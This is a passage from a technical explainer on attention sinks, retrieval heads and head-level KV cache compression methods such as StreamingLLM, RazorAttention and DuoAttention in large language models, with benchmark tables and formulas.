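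The team also joined exam questions from the ARC dataset into one long stream, to imitate a chat with many rounds. With a cache of 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.4% of the easier questions correctly, almost the same as when it received each question separately. With a plain window, it scored 0.1%. Each question is self-contained, so this test measures whether the model remains coherent, but not whether it remembers earlier text.

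### Training a model with its own sink

If models use their first tokens as sinks for lack of anything better, a purpose-built sink should make those tokens dispensable. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training three models with 160 million parameters. One was a standard model. The second had a learned sink token at the start of every training text. The third had a *zero sink*, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

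$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is token $i$'s attention score for token $j$. The extra 1 acts like a token whose key and value are zero, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. The table gives perplexity on one PG19 text with a cache of 1,024 tokens. For the second model, the learned sink counts as the first of the initial tokens.

| Model | No initial tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
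|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |

The learned sink token works as intended, since the model needs only that token and the recent ones. The model also did about as well as the standard one on seven sets of short questions. Adding a second learned sink token brought no benefit. The model with two came to rely on both, and its perplexity rose to 25.73 when the cache kept only one.

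The zero sink did not replace the first tokens. A model with this sink can always discard attention, yet it collapsed when it lost its initial tokens, perhaps partly because the sink's score is fixed at zero. To give the sink 96% of the attention among 1,000 ordinary tokens, a head would have to score every one of those tokens at about −10. With a learned key, training can raise the key's own score instead. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, an extra learned key with a value of zero completely replaced the first token.

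### What the model can no longer use

StreamingLLM keeps a model fluent but does not extend the model's memory. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama-2-7B that accepts 32,000 tokens. They fed it a stream of short lines and repeatedly asked about a line a fixed distance back. The table gives accuracy for four cache sizes.

| Tokens since the answer | 2,048 cached | 4,096 cached | 8,192 cached | 16,384 cached |
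|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.8% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| 1,840 | 75.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | 73.8% |
| 2,300 | 0% | 61.6% | 50.1% | 40.5% |
| 4,600 | 0% | 0% | 62.8% | 46.9% |
| 9,200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.7% |
| 18,400 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy drops to zero once the answer has left the cache. The remaining tokens attended to the answer before it was evicted, so their keys and values could have preserved some of it, but in this test they did not preserve enough for the model to answer any question correctly.

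This loss does not show up in perplexity at all. MPT-7B had a perplexity of 14.12 with a cache of 256 tokens and 14.99 with one of 2,048, so it predicted the books slightly better with an eighth of the cache memory. Llama-2-7B also did better with 2,048 tokens than with 4,096. Since perplexity did not improve when these models could attend to more text, it can't be used to detect that older text is missing. The stable results over 4 million tokens are therefore evidence that the models remain fluent, but not that they can use the older text.

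The content at the start of a prompt can also matter, and the four tokens that are enough for a sink preserve almost none of it. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 18.7 when given only the first and last 1,750 tokens of each input. StreamingLLM scored 11.6 when it kept the first four tokens and the 3,496 most recent ones, but 18.2 when it divided the same cache evenly between the beginning and the end.

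### LM-Infinite

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed nearly the same method at the same time in *LM-Infinite*. They began by asking why models fail on texts longer than those in training, and identified three causes. Unfamiliar distances between tokens produce abnormally large attention scores. More tokens spread attention more thinly than in training. The first tokens have vectors unlike any others, so a head that can no longer attend to them produces unfamiliar outputs.

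LM-Infinite lets each token attend to the first few tokens and to a window of recent tokens equal in length to the training texts. Keeping anywhere from 5 to 100 first tokens worked about equally well, while keeping none worked much worse. To avoid unfamiliar distances, LM-Infinite caps distances at the training length $L$ instead of renumbering the cache, so the model treats a token at distance $d$ as if it were at distance $\min(d, L)$.

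Han and colleagues tested the restricted attention pattern and the distance limit separately on LLaMA-7B. The attention pattern alone failed as soon as the text exceeded the training length, and the distance limit alone led to steadily worse predictions, while the combination was stable. This result supports the renumbering in StreamingLLM, which likewise keeps distances within the range the model was trained on.

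With both parts, Llama-2 predicted text stably over 200 million tokens, a sequence made by repeatedly drawing academic papers and joining them. On texts of 32,000 tokens, LM-Infinite decoded 2.7 times faster than the original model and used 7.5 times less memory. This speedup is relative to full attention, unlike StreamingLLM's 22.2-fold speedup.

LM-Infinite can optionally recover information from the middle of a text by letting each head in the higher layers attend to the five middle tokens with the highest scores. With this option, Llama-2-7b-chat found a passkey hidden in texts of 6,000 to 16,000 tokens 81.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the input was simply cut to its latest 4,000 tokens. On questions about scientific papers, the gain was much smaller, from 30.1 to 31.3. To find the highest-scoring tokens, the model has to compare each query with the keys of all the middle tokens,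 so it cannot delete those keys, and the cache no longer has a fixed size.

### Support in current software

Software developers adopted StreamingLLM quickly. According to MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Intel added it to a library for running models on ordinary processors in October 2023. Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used Transformers library, followed in December 2023, and NVIDIA added it to its TensorRT-LLM engine in January 2024. Researchers also demonstrated it on iPhones, where memory is scarce.

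Two of these projects have since moved away from the method. Hugging Face had offered it as a cache type called SinkCache, but deprecated it and then moved the code to a community repository in June 2025, as gante (2025) described in *[generate] move SinkCache to a custom_generate repo*. Users can still run it from there, but Hugging Face's *sink_cache* warns that the model can't generate text that depends on discarded context. In version 5.8.1 of the main library, which Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* describes, no cache type preserves sinks. The library does limit the cache to a recent window for models designed that way, such as Mistral and Gemma 2.

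NVIDIA is making a similar change. Its *KV Cache System* lists the setting for the number of sink tokens as deprecated and due for removal. The sliding window described in its *Long Sequences* keeps only the last $N$ tokens, and $N$ can differ by layer. This suits models trained with such windows, but a model trained with full attention could collapse as Llama-2 did.

The original problem is also less pressing than it was in 2023, because some models now accept a million tokens or more. Others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, have a sink built into the architecture, in the form of a learned number added to the softmax in each head.

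Researchers still use StreamingLLM as a baseline for newer methods. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (Jin, 2026) tests it on a model based on Qwen3-4B that solved competition mathematics problems through long chains of reasoning. With a limit of 2,048 cached tokens, accuracy was about 11% on the 2024 problems and 12% on the 2025 problems, compared with 14.4% and 17.1% for a full cache. Su and colleagues report that many methods for compressing the cache, or for attending to only part of it, also keep sink tokens alongside the other tokens they select.

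## Which heads fetch information from far back in the text?

A model running StreamingLLM cannot answer questions about text that has left its cache. A full cache prevents this, but it stores every past token for every head, and only some heads may need distant tokens. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for these heads by recording which ones copy details from the input into the answer, and called them retrieval heads. Other researchers have since used the same name for heads selected in other ways, including by measuring the damage done when a head's cache is cut.

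### The retrieval score

The method uses the needle-in-a-haystack test. As the model writes its answer, Wu and colleagues record where each head puts its attention. They count a head as copying a token if two conditions hold:

- The token that the model generates belongs to the needle.
- The token to which the head gives the most attention is inside the needle and is the same as the generated token.

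The head's score for one test is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, and the bars denote the number of tokens in a set. If the needle has ten tokens and the model repeats all of them, a head that attends most to the correct token at nine of the ten steps scores 0.9. A head that does so only for the two tokens of a place name scores 0.2.

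The score depends on whether the right token gets the most attention, not on how much it gets. A head that gives 0.5 of its attention to the first token of the input and 0.4 to the right needle token scores zero at that step. The head may still pass on much of the needle token's information, because the first token's value vector is usually close to zero and adds little to the head's output.

Wu and colleagues used three combinations of question, needle and haystack. They tested each combination at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 different depths, for about 600 tests per model. They checked that the models could not answer the questions from training alone. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was at least 0.1.

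### How many heads qualify, and in which models

The tests covered models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, only about 3% to 6% of heads reached the threshold, or 30 to 60 heads in a model with 1,024. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used a simpler version of the score on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that 4% to 9% of heads qualified.

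Models derived from the same base model largely share their retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further on long texts or on conversations, and found correlations above 0.8 between their heads' retrieval scores. Llama-2-7B, trained only on much shorter texts, already had the retrieval heads that its 80,000-token version uses. Long-context training therefore seems to extend the range of existing heads rather than create new ones.

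Between families, the correlation was below 0.1. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same role to appear at the same position in two models trained separately. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the families retrieve information differently.

Some heads copy part of the needle in every test, while others do so only for certain words or contexts. Llama-2-7B-80K has 12 heads that copied at least one token in every test, and Yi-6B-200K has 36. Even these heads may miss much of the needle.

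The set of active heads also changes from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying criterion at every step while Llama-3.1-8B repeated random strings of characters. On average, about 13 heads were copying at any one step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. Of the heads that were copying at either of two consecutive steps, only 28% were copying at both.

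### Switching retrieval heads off

A head could attend to the right token without affecting the answer, so Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring heads and gave the models new needle tests. With 50 heads masked, or about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads had much less effect. Bayram found a sharper contrast in OLMo-2-7B, where masking 87 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect on it.

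Retrieval got gradually worse as more heads were masked. When only the strongest heads were masked, the model's answer might include the sandwich but leave out the park. When more were masked, the answer was fabricated, such as going to the beach. It was still fluent, so masking had impaired retrieval without removing the model's ability to write.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a fixed list of heads is enough to explain retrieval. At each step, they let Llama-3.1-8B choose a token, identified the heads that had copied it, masked them and made the model choose again. This hurt performance far more than masking the same number of heads, on average, from the top of a fixed list. The comparison favours the changing set, because masking that set always removes the heads that have just attended to the right token, but it does show that heads with low average scores can be important at particular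 steps. When the team masked only some of the active heads, heads from the fixed list took over part of the copying, but accuracy still fell.

### Questions about documents and written reasoning

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on a more realistic task, answering questions that GPT-4 wrote about news articles too recent to be in Mistral's training data. Masking Mistral's retrieval heads lowered F1, a measure of the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another. Masking random non-retrieval heads had no significant effect. The losses from masking retrieval heads were much smaller than on the needle test, so other heads probably contribute more when the answer is not an isolated sentence in unrelated text.

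Wu and colleagues also tested the model on general knowledge, questions that combine several facts, and school mathematics. Masking retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered directly, but lowered its scores considerably when it wrote out its reasoning first, because it missed details in the question. The researchers suggest that direct answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward blocks, while each step of written reasoning refers back to earlier text.

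Models can also need retrieval heads when they answer directly, if the answer depends on the text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered short records through passages of about 10,000 tokens and asked models to state the number of records without any reasoning. Masking the 32 heads in Qwen3-8B that attended most strongly and broadly to the records changed the model's count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, masking six heads changed the count by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads.

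Shan and colleagues had to select these heads by their attention to the records, because the total does not appear in the text for any head to copy. Their result suggests that what matters is whether the model needs the text, not whether it writes out its reasoning. Writing does change how the heads retrieve information, because when the model lists the records before counting them, its heads attend to one at a time instead of many at once.

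### Retrieval heads that attend to the sink

Models sometimes fail the needle test even with all their heads intact. Wu and colleagues found three kinds of failure. In the first, the model repeated only part of the needle. In the second, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. In the third, the model invented an answer, and its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the input.

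In this third failure, a retrieval head that finds no match can attend to the attention sink instead and add almost nothing, and the rest of the model then continues the sentence without the missing detail. The attention pattern does not show why the head found no match. The attention to the sink is more likely a result of the failed search than its cause.

A head needed for long documents could therefore look inactive on texts that require no retrieval, much as the Llama-2 head that matters only for code looks inactive on other text.

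### How retrieval heads differ from induction heads

Induction heads also copy from earlier text, but they do so to continue a repeated pattern. Bayram says a retrieval head copies a passage because it answers a question, even if the passage is far away and does not repeat the words just before the answer. Wu and colleagues likewise describe retrieval heads as passing on information that the context calls for, and induction heads as inferring a rule from repetition.

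The retrieval score does not fully separate retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written the first word of the needle, the rest of the answer repeats an earlier passage, so an induction head can continue it. At each step, such a head would attend to the next needle token as the model generates it, which is what the score counts. With a ten-token needle, a perfect induction head could score 0.9 without helping to find the needle. In practice its score would probably be lower, since common words such as "in" also occur elsewhere in the haystack.

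Induction heads also matter for repeating longer passages. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test in which models learned from examples to recall lists in order. After recalling one item, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally gave the next with a probability of 0.98. Masking 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while masking 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Some of the heads that complete a needle may therefore be induction heads, while other heads may locate it.

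### Does the score find the right heads?

The retrieval score counts only literal copying and comes from a test that rewards it, so a head that helps the model paraphrase a passage or draw a conclusion from it can score zero.

The choice of task affects which heads score highly. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, trained separate copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three long-context tasks and compared their retrieval scores, with a similarity of 1 meaning the same pattern of scores. The similarity was 0.84 between two tasks that involved answering questions about documents. The third task, citing the right documents, had similarities of only 0.44 and 0.59 with those two. These fell to 0.15 and 0.28 when Zhao and colleagues scored heads in the citation task by their attention to the supporting evidence instead of the document's number.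 Some of the difference between tasks may come from the separate training.

Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on how they are measured. Bayram compared two ways of detecting them on the needle test, one based on where a head attends just before the answer and the other on where it attends while the model produces the answer. Of the heads found by at least one method, 47% were found by both in OLMo-2-7B and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. Masking a list of heads can show that the model needs some of them, but not that the list is complete or that every head on it is necessary.

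A model can also have the right heads but use them less effectively than another model does. Zhao and colleagues trained one model on real questions and another on artificial lookup tables, and some of the same retrieval heads were active in both. The model trained on lookup tables scored 0.48 on the real questions. Its score rose to 0.73 when they replaced the outputs of its shared heads with those from the first model, but only to 0.50 when they replaced random heads.

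### Query-focused retrieval heads

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, proposed a score that does not depend on copying. They place a question after a set of documents and measure how much attention the question's tokens give to the relevant ones. For a question $q$ and the tokens $D^{*}$ of the relevant documents, the score of head $h$ is

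$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^{*}} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$$

where $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ and $|q|$ is the number of tokens in the question. If a question has three tokens that give the relevant documents 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 of their attention, the head scores 0.3. The final score is an average over many questions. The heads with the highest scores are called query-focused retrieval heads, or QRHeads.

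Unlike the copying score, QRscore counts all the attention that reaches the relevant text, even if the attention sink gets more. To compute it, the researchers need to know only which documents are relevant, and the model does not have to generate an answer. They used 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two lists share 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. Random selections of these sizes from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 1 and 4, so the lists are clearly related, but they differ most among the highest-ranked heads. Masking the top 32 QRHeads left the model almost unable to find a needle. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though Zhang and colleagues had used the needle test to select them. This is strong evidence that the copying score misses important heads, at least in this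 model.

### Using QRHeads to search a text

QRHeads can also be used for search. Zhang and colleagues split a long text into passages, gave the model all of them with the question, and ranked the passages by their average attention from 16 QRHeads. To correct for passages that attract attention regardless of the question, they subtracted the attention each passage received when the question was replaced with "N/A". The model then answered using only the top passages.

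The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LongMemEval, with ten passages selected, and on CLIPPER, with five. In CLIPPER, the model judges whether claims about books are true. Stella is a separate search model.

| Passages ranked by | LongMemEval: relevant passages found | LongMemEval: accuracy | CLIPPER: relevant passages found | CLIPPER: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella | 77.6% | 58.4% | 90.0% | 39.6% |
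| All attention heads | 85.3% | 58.1% | 95.4% | 42.3% |
| 16 QRHeads | 91.8% | 60.2% | 97.0% | 44.4% |

Selecting passages with QRHeads improved accuracy by more than 10% on both tests compared with giving the model the full text. Selecting them with all the heads was only about two points less accurate, so much of the gain comes from shortening the text. Finding the relevant passages also doesn't always improve accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct found 94.6% of them in CLIPPER, but its accuracy was 24.4%, slightly below the 25.2% it had with the full text.

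The heads also helped with re-ranking, which means improving the order of results from a simple search. On 11 datasets from the BEIR search benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 49.7 with QRHeads and 48.5 with all heads, compared with 38.4 for the original order. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 50.1 with QRHeads. It scored 51.9 when asked to sort the passages in small groups, but that required more than 200 rounds of generation per search.

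Zhang and colleagues changed both the score and the data used to choose heads, so they also tried the new score with the old needle test. On a shuffled version of BEIR, the original copying heads scored 43.4, heads chosen by QRscore on the needle test scored 46.8, and heads chosen by QRscore on real search questions scored 47.5. Most of the improvement came from the new score. Unlike the masking experiment, this comparison favours QRHeads, because it ranks passages by attention, which is also how QRscore selects heads.

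QRHeads often still identify the right text when the model's answers get worse. In *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a long list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, QRHeads still ranked the right connection among the top 5%, but the attention it received fell sharply. Ye and colleagues used the QRHeads' rankings to increase every head's attention to the highest-ranked tokens during decoding. This improved scores on two long-context benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms, without further training.

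### Scoring what a head writes

Both scores measure where a head attends, not what it adds to the residual stream, and the two can differ when the answer requires an inference. If a text connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who has been to France, a useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" while making "Yuki" more likely as the next token.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, scored heads with a method called LOCOS. It measures how much each head's output from the needle raises the model's score for the correct answer token, then subtracts the effect of an equally long stretch of other text. They tested it on NoLiMa, a version of the needle test in which the question shares few or no words with the needle. They disabled a head by replacing its queries, which help determine where it attends, with an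 average query that doesn't change with the text.

With all heads active, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Disabling 50 of the original copying heads lowered its score to 0.292, while disabling 50 LOCOS heads lowered it to zero. The latter did not affect the model's ability to recall facts from training or do simple arithmetic. In five of the six models tested, disabling 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero.

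Much of this improvement does not depend on measuring the head's output. Gema and colleagues tried a version of LOCOS that compares only the attention to the needle with the attention to other text. Disabling the 50 heads it selected lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, about halfway between the other two results. In Gemma-3-27B, this simpler version selected more important heads than LOCOS. The comparison did not include QRHeads.

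The original score also remains useful for some tasks. On questions that combine several facts from a long text, disabling the copying heads did more damage than disabling LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. LOCOS heads were important for literal retrieval in five of the six models. The methods therefore select overlapping parts of a larger group of heads, and a model may need heads that any one method leaves out. An engineer who uses one method's list to decide which keys and values to delete risks deleting some that the model needs.

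### Training with retrieval heads in view

Ma and Okazaki's *From Interpretability to Performance* (January 2026) uses retrieval heads to improve a model's training. In their method, RetMask, the model answers each of a set of ordinary chatbot user requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked. A training method called direct preference optimisation then makes the normal answers more likely relative to the impaired ones, without a person or another model having to judge which answer is better.

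They selected the heads with the original copying score, which gave 40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training used about 294,000 pairs of answers. The requests averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495, but the team tested the model on texts of up to 128,000 tokens with HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks. The table shows scores at 128,000 tokens. The rows below the first differ only in which answers the model learned to avoid.

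| Answers to avoid | Average of 7 tasks | Citing sources | Re-ranking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 46.40 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 27.81 |
| From the model without its retrieval heads | 48.68 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 33.45 |
| From the model without the same number of other heads | 47.19 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 34.62 |
| From a smaller model | 47.53 | 4.22 | 13.44 | 33.12 |

RetMask raised the average by 2.28 points, but training a model to avoid a smaller model's answers achieved about half of that gain without involving retrieval heads. Summarising improved by a similar amount in all three trained models, so that gain does not depend on retrieval heads. Re-ranking improved only with RetMask, which makes it the clearest case in which retrieval heads mattered. Citing sources improved by 70% in relative terms but remained poor. The amount of training data also mattered, as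 the average rose only to 46.89 with about 10,000 pairs.

After training, the masked heads' retrieval scores had risen by 0.051 on average, while the other heads' scores had barely changed. Most scores on general tests stayed about the same or improved, but Llama's score on a programming test fell from 0.71 to 0.68.

The method also helped Qwen3-8B and two Olmo-3 models, but by less. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B improved from 44.73 to 45.62, and masking random heads instead gave a slightly better 45.86. Ma and Okazaki attribute the smaller gains to how retrieval is distributed among the heads. In Llama, a few heads do most of the copying, so masking them produces clearly worse answers for the model to avoid. In Qwen3, more heads do the copying and can partly compensate for the masked ones, so the answers with and without masking differ less.

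## How can a full cache be kept for only some heads?

StreamingLLM cuts the cache of every head in the same way, including heads that would have retrieved an answer from the deleted text. Three later methods avoid this by sorting the heads into two groups. Retrieval heads keep the keys and values of every token. Streaming heads, which work nearly as well without distant text, keep only those of sinks and recent tokens.

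The methods differ in how they sort the heads. RazorAttention looks for heads that follow repetitions in random text. DuoAttention measures how much the model's output changes when a head can no longer attend to distant tokens. Autonomy-of-Heads calculates the labels from the model's weights, without processing any text.

### The shared design

Suppose a model reads $N$ tokens, a share $r$ of its KV heads keeps all of them, and each remaining KV head keeps $w$. The cache then shrinks to this fraction of its full size:

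$$r + (1-r)\,\frac{w}{N}$$

If half the heads keep every token and the others keep 320, the cache is 66% of its full size for a text of 1,000 tokens and 50.2% for a text of 100,000. On a long text, the saving depends almost entirely on the share of heads that keep every token.

Cutting a head's cache is milder than masking the head, because the head still adds its output to the residual stream, using only the tokens it has kept. It can also use distant text indirectly if a retrieval head in an earlier layer has copied a detail from that text into the current token's vector. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *RazorAttention* that models generally work this way, with retrieval heads gathering information and the other heads processing it.

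Many other methods delete individual tokens that seem unimportant, so they risk losing information needed to answer a later question. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that get the most attention from the end of the prompt, where the question usually is. Tang and colleagues inserted two sentences about people's favourite numbers into an unrelated document of 8,000 tokens and asked Qwen1.5-7B-Chat about each number in turn. The model answered both questions with RazorAttention and neither with H2O. With SnapKV, it answered the first but responded to the second with a string of exclamation marks.

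A needle test on Llama-3.1-70B supports this example. SnapKV scored 100% when it could use the question to select tokens, but 69.75% when it could not. RazorAttention, which never uses the question, scored 98.33% on texts up to four times as long.

Sorting heads in advance also works well with FlashAttention, a widely used program that computes attention without storing the full table of weights. H2O needs those weights to rank tokens, so it can't use FlashAttention without modification.

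### RazorAttention and repeated random tokens

To find retrieval heads, Tang and colleagues generate a sequence of, for example, 2,500 random tokens, repeat it four times and run the model on it. They then compute two scores for each head. The echo score is the attention weight from each token to earlier copies of itself. The induction score is the weight from each token to the tokens that followed those copies, which is the pattern an induction head shows. In "A B C … A B", attention from the second "B" to the first raises the head's echo score, and attention from the second "B" to "C" raises its induction score.

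RazorAttention keeps a full cache for the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores. It computes these scores on repeated random tokens, so it needs no dataset and the input contains few patterns besides the repetition. Unlike the copy-based retrieval score, these scores count all the attention weight on the right token, even if another token receives more. But they measure only responses to exact repetition, so they may miss heads that find a passage by its meaning.

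The share of protected heads matters. On a needle test with Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, Tang and colleagues always protected the top 1% by echo score and varied the rest:

| Heads protected by induction score | Needle score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69.54% |
| 8% | 78.40% |
| 11% | 84.55% |
| 14% | 86.59% |
| Full cache for all heads | 87.05% |

Only 3% to 6% of heads counted as retrieval heads under Wu and colleagues' copying score. Keeping a full cache for a similar share of heads here leaves a large gap, so many lower-ranked heads evidently contribute too.

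Echo heads also helped Llama-2-7B-80K find needles, although they make up only 1% of all heads. Tang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may depend on them. This is a guess, because the mechanism Olsson and colleagues described relies on a different kind of head, which attends to the previous token.

### Where the 3.125-fold compression comes from

Each unprotected head keeps the first four tokens and the most recent 4,000 tokens or one fifth of the text, whichever is more. For a text of at least 20,000 tokens, the cache is therefore

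$$0.15 \times 1 + 0.85 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32$$

of its full size, ignoring the four sinks. Dividing 1 by 0.32 gives the reported 3.125-fold compression, a reduction of 68%. Shorter texts save less. At 8,000 tokens the unprotected heads keep half the text, so the cache is still 57.5% of its full size, and at 4,000 tokens there is no saving.

Grouped-query attention reduces the saving further. An earlier version of *RazorAttention* (2024) keeps the full cache for a whole group if any query head in it qualifies. Suppose 15% of query heads qualify and are scattered at random among groups of four. The chance that a group contains at least one is $1-0.85^4$, or about 48%. On a long text, the cache would be about 58% of its full size, only a 1.7-fold compression. The saving is larger if the qualifying heads cluster in the same groups.

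### The compensation token

RazorAttention does not discard the distant tokens of unprotected heads completely. It replaces them with one compensation token, whose key and value are the averages of the deleted ones. If $D$ is the set of deleted tokens and $N_d$ is their number:

$$\hat{k} = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{m \in D} k_m, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{m \in D} v_m$$

A head with query $q$ then outputs

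$$o = \frac{N_d\, e^{q \cdot \hat{k}}\, \hat{v} + \sum_{n \notin D} e^{q \cdot k_n} v_n}{N_d\, e^{q \cdot \hat{k}} + \sum_{n \notin D} e^{q \cdot k_n}}$$

where the usual division of scores by $\sqrt{d}$ is left out for brevity. The factor $N_d$ makes the average count as many times as there were deleted tokens. If all the deleted keys were identical, the output would be exactly the same as with a full cache, even if the values differed.

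The approximation fails when a head's output depends on one particular deleted token. Suppose one of 1,000 deleted tokens scores 10 and the rest score 0. With a full cache, that token would get about 96% of the attention within the group. The compensation token averages its value equally with the other 999, which almost erases its contribution. The group's total weight before softmax normalization also falls from about 23,000 to about 1,010. A compensation token can approximate weak attention spread over many tokens, but not a retrieval head's precise attention, which fits its use only in heads that rarely retrieve distant details. When Tang and colleagues removed the compensation token, needle results for Llama-2-7B-80K became clearly worse.

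### Protecting the right heads

To test the selection, Tang and colleagues kept a full cache for different sets of heads in Qwen1.5-7B and limited the other heads to the most recent 4,000 tokens. They scored the model on three sets of questions about documents.

| Heads with a full cache | MultiFieldQA-en | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.94% | 50.96% | 36.36% |
| None | 37.36% | 42.36% | 31.33% |
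| 15% at random | 38.33% | 42.46% | 31.97% |
| 15% chosen as retrieval heads | 46.66% | 50.49% | 36.12% |

Protecting the selected heads restores nearly all of the lost accuracy, while protecting random heads barely helps. The three scores in the last row match, up to rounding, those of the complete method on the same tasks, which suggests that they include the compensation token. Protecting heads without that token may therefore lose somewhat more accuracy than the row shows. In the 2024 version, protecting the selected heads gave a score of 45.48% on MultiFieldQA-en, 1.5 points below the full cache, and protecting random heads again gave no benefit.

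The complete method also did well on LongBench, a set of tasks such as answering questions about long documents, summarising them and completing code. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Full cache | RazorAttention | H2O | StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 36.03 | 35.87 | 34.16 | 17.00 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 46.15 | 45.97 | 44.29 | 22.29 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35.44 | 34.86 | 32.89 | 9.86 |
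| Baichuan2-13B | 36.41 | 36.45 | 35.69 | 16.27 |

RazorAttention stays within 0.6 points of the full cache in every model. However, the Llama-3-8B-Instruct result does not show that it works at threefold compression. The model handles 8,192 tokens, and at that length every unprotected head keeps nearly half the text, so the cache can't shrink below about 56% of its full size. In a harder test, Tang and colleagues ran GLM-9B-1M on needle-in-a-haystack texts of up to about a million tokens and doubled the share of protected heads to 30%. The model still found almost every needle with about half the cache.

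Baichuan2-13B needs a different sorting rule because it uses ALiBi's distance penalty instead of rotary encoding. If $B$ is the highest score that content alone can give and $l_h$ is the penalty per token in head $h$, Tang and colleagues keep the most recent

$$L_h = \frac{B - \log \epsilon}{l_h}$$

tokens. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.001, intending that no deleted token would have received more than 0.1% of the attention. With $B = 10$, a head with a penalty of 0.5 per token keeps 34 tokens, while one with a penalty of 0.004 keeps about 4,200. Their proof assumes that a token's score for itself is never negative. Without that assumption, $B$ has to be doubled for the guarantee to hold.

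Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *BOSCH*, where they used RazorAttention's ranking to choose which half of the heads in Qwen3 models to limit to a 1,024-token window. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 99.1 to 82.4 on needle tests and from 57.1 to 29.2 on LongBench. Qwen3-14B's scores fell less, from 99.6 to 88.0 and from 58.4 to 45.6. These tests protected more heads than RazorAttention normally does, but the other heads had a much shorter window. A ranking that works when unprotected heads keep at least 4,000 tokens may therefore fail when they keep far fewer.

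### DuoAttention and damage to the output

DuoAttention classifies a KV head as a retrieval head if restricting it to sinks and recent tokens substantially changes the model's output. Xiao and colleagues argue that attention weights alone are a poor way to identify these heads, because the weights don't reflect the value vectors or the effect of a change on later layers. The definition also works for grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one cache, because it applies to the whole group at once.

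Testing every combination of heads would take far too long, so the team gives each KV head an adjustable gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The gate mixes the output of full attention with the output of attention to sinks and recent tokens only:

$$o = \alpha\, o_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha)\, o_{\text{streaming}}$$

All gates start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training then adjusts only the gates. Llama-3-8B has 256 KV heads, so it has 256 gates to train, compared with about eight billion parameters in the model.

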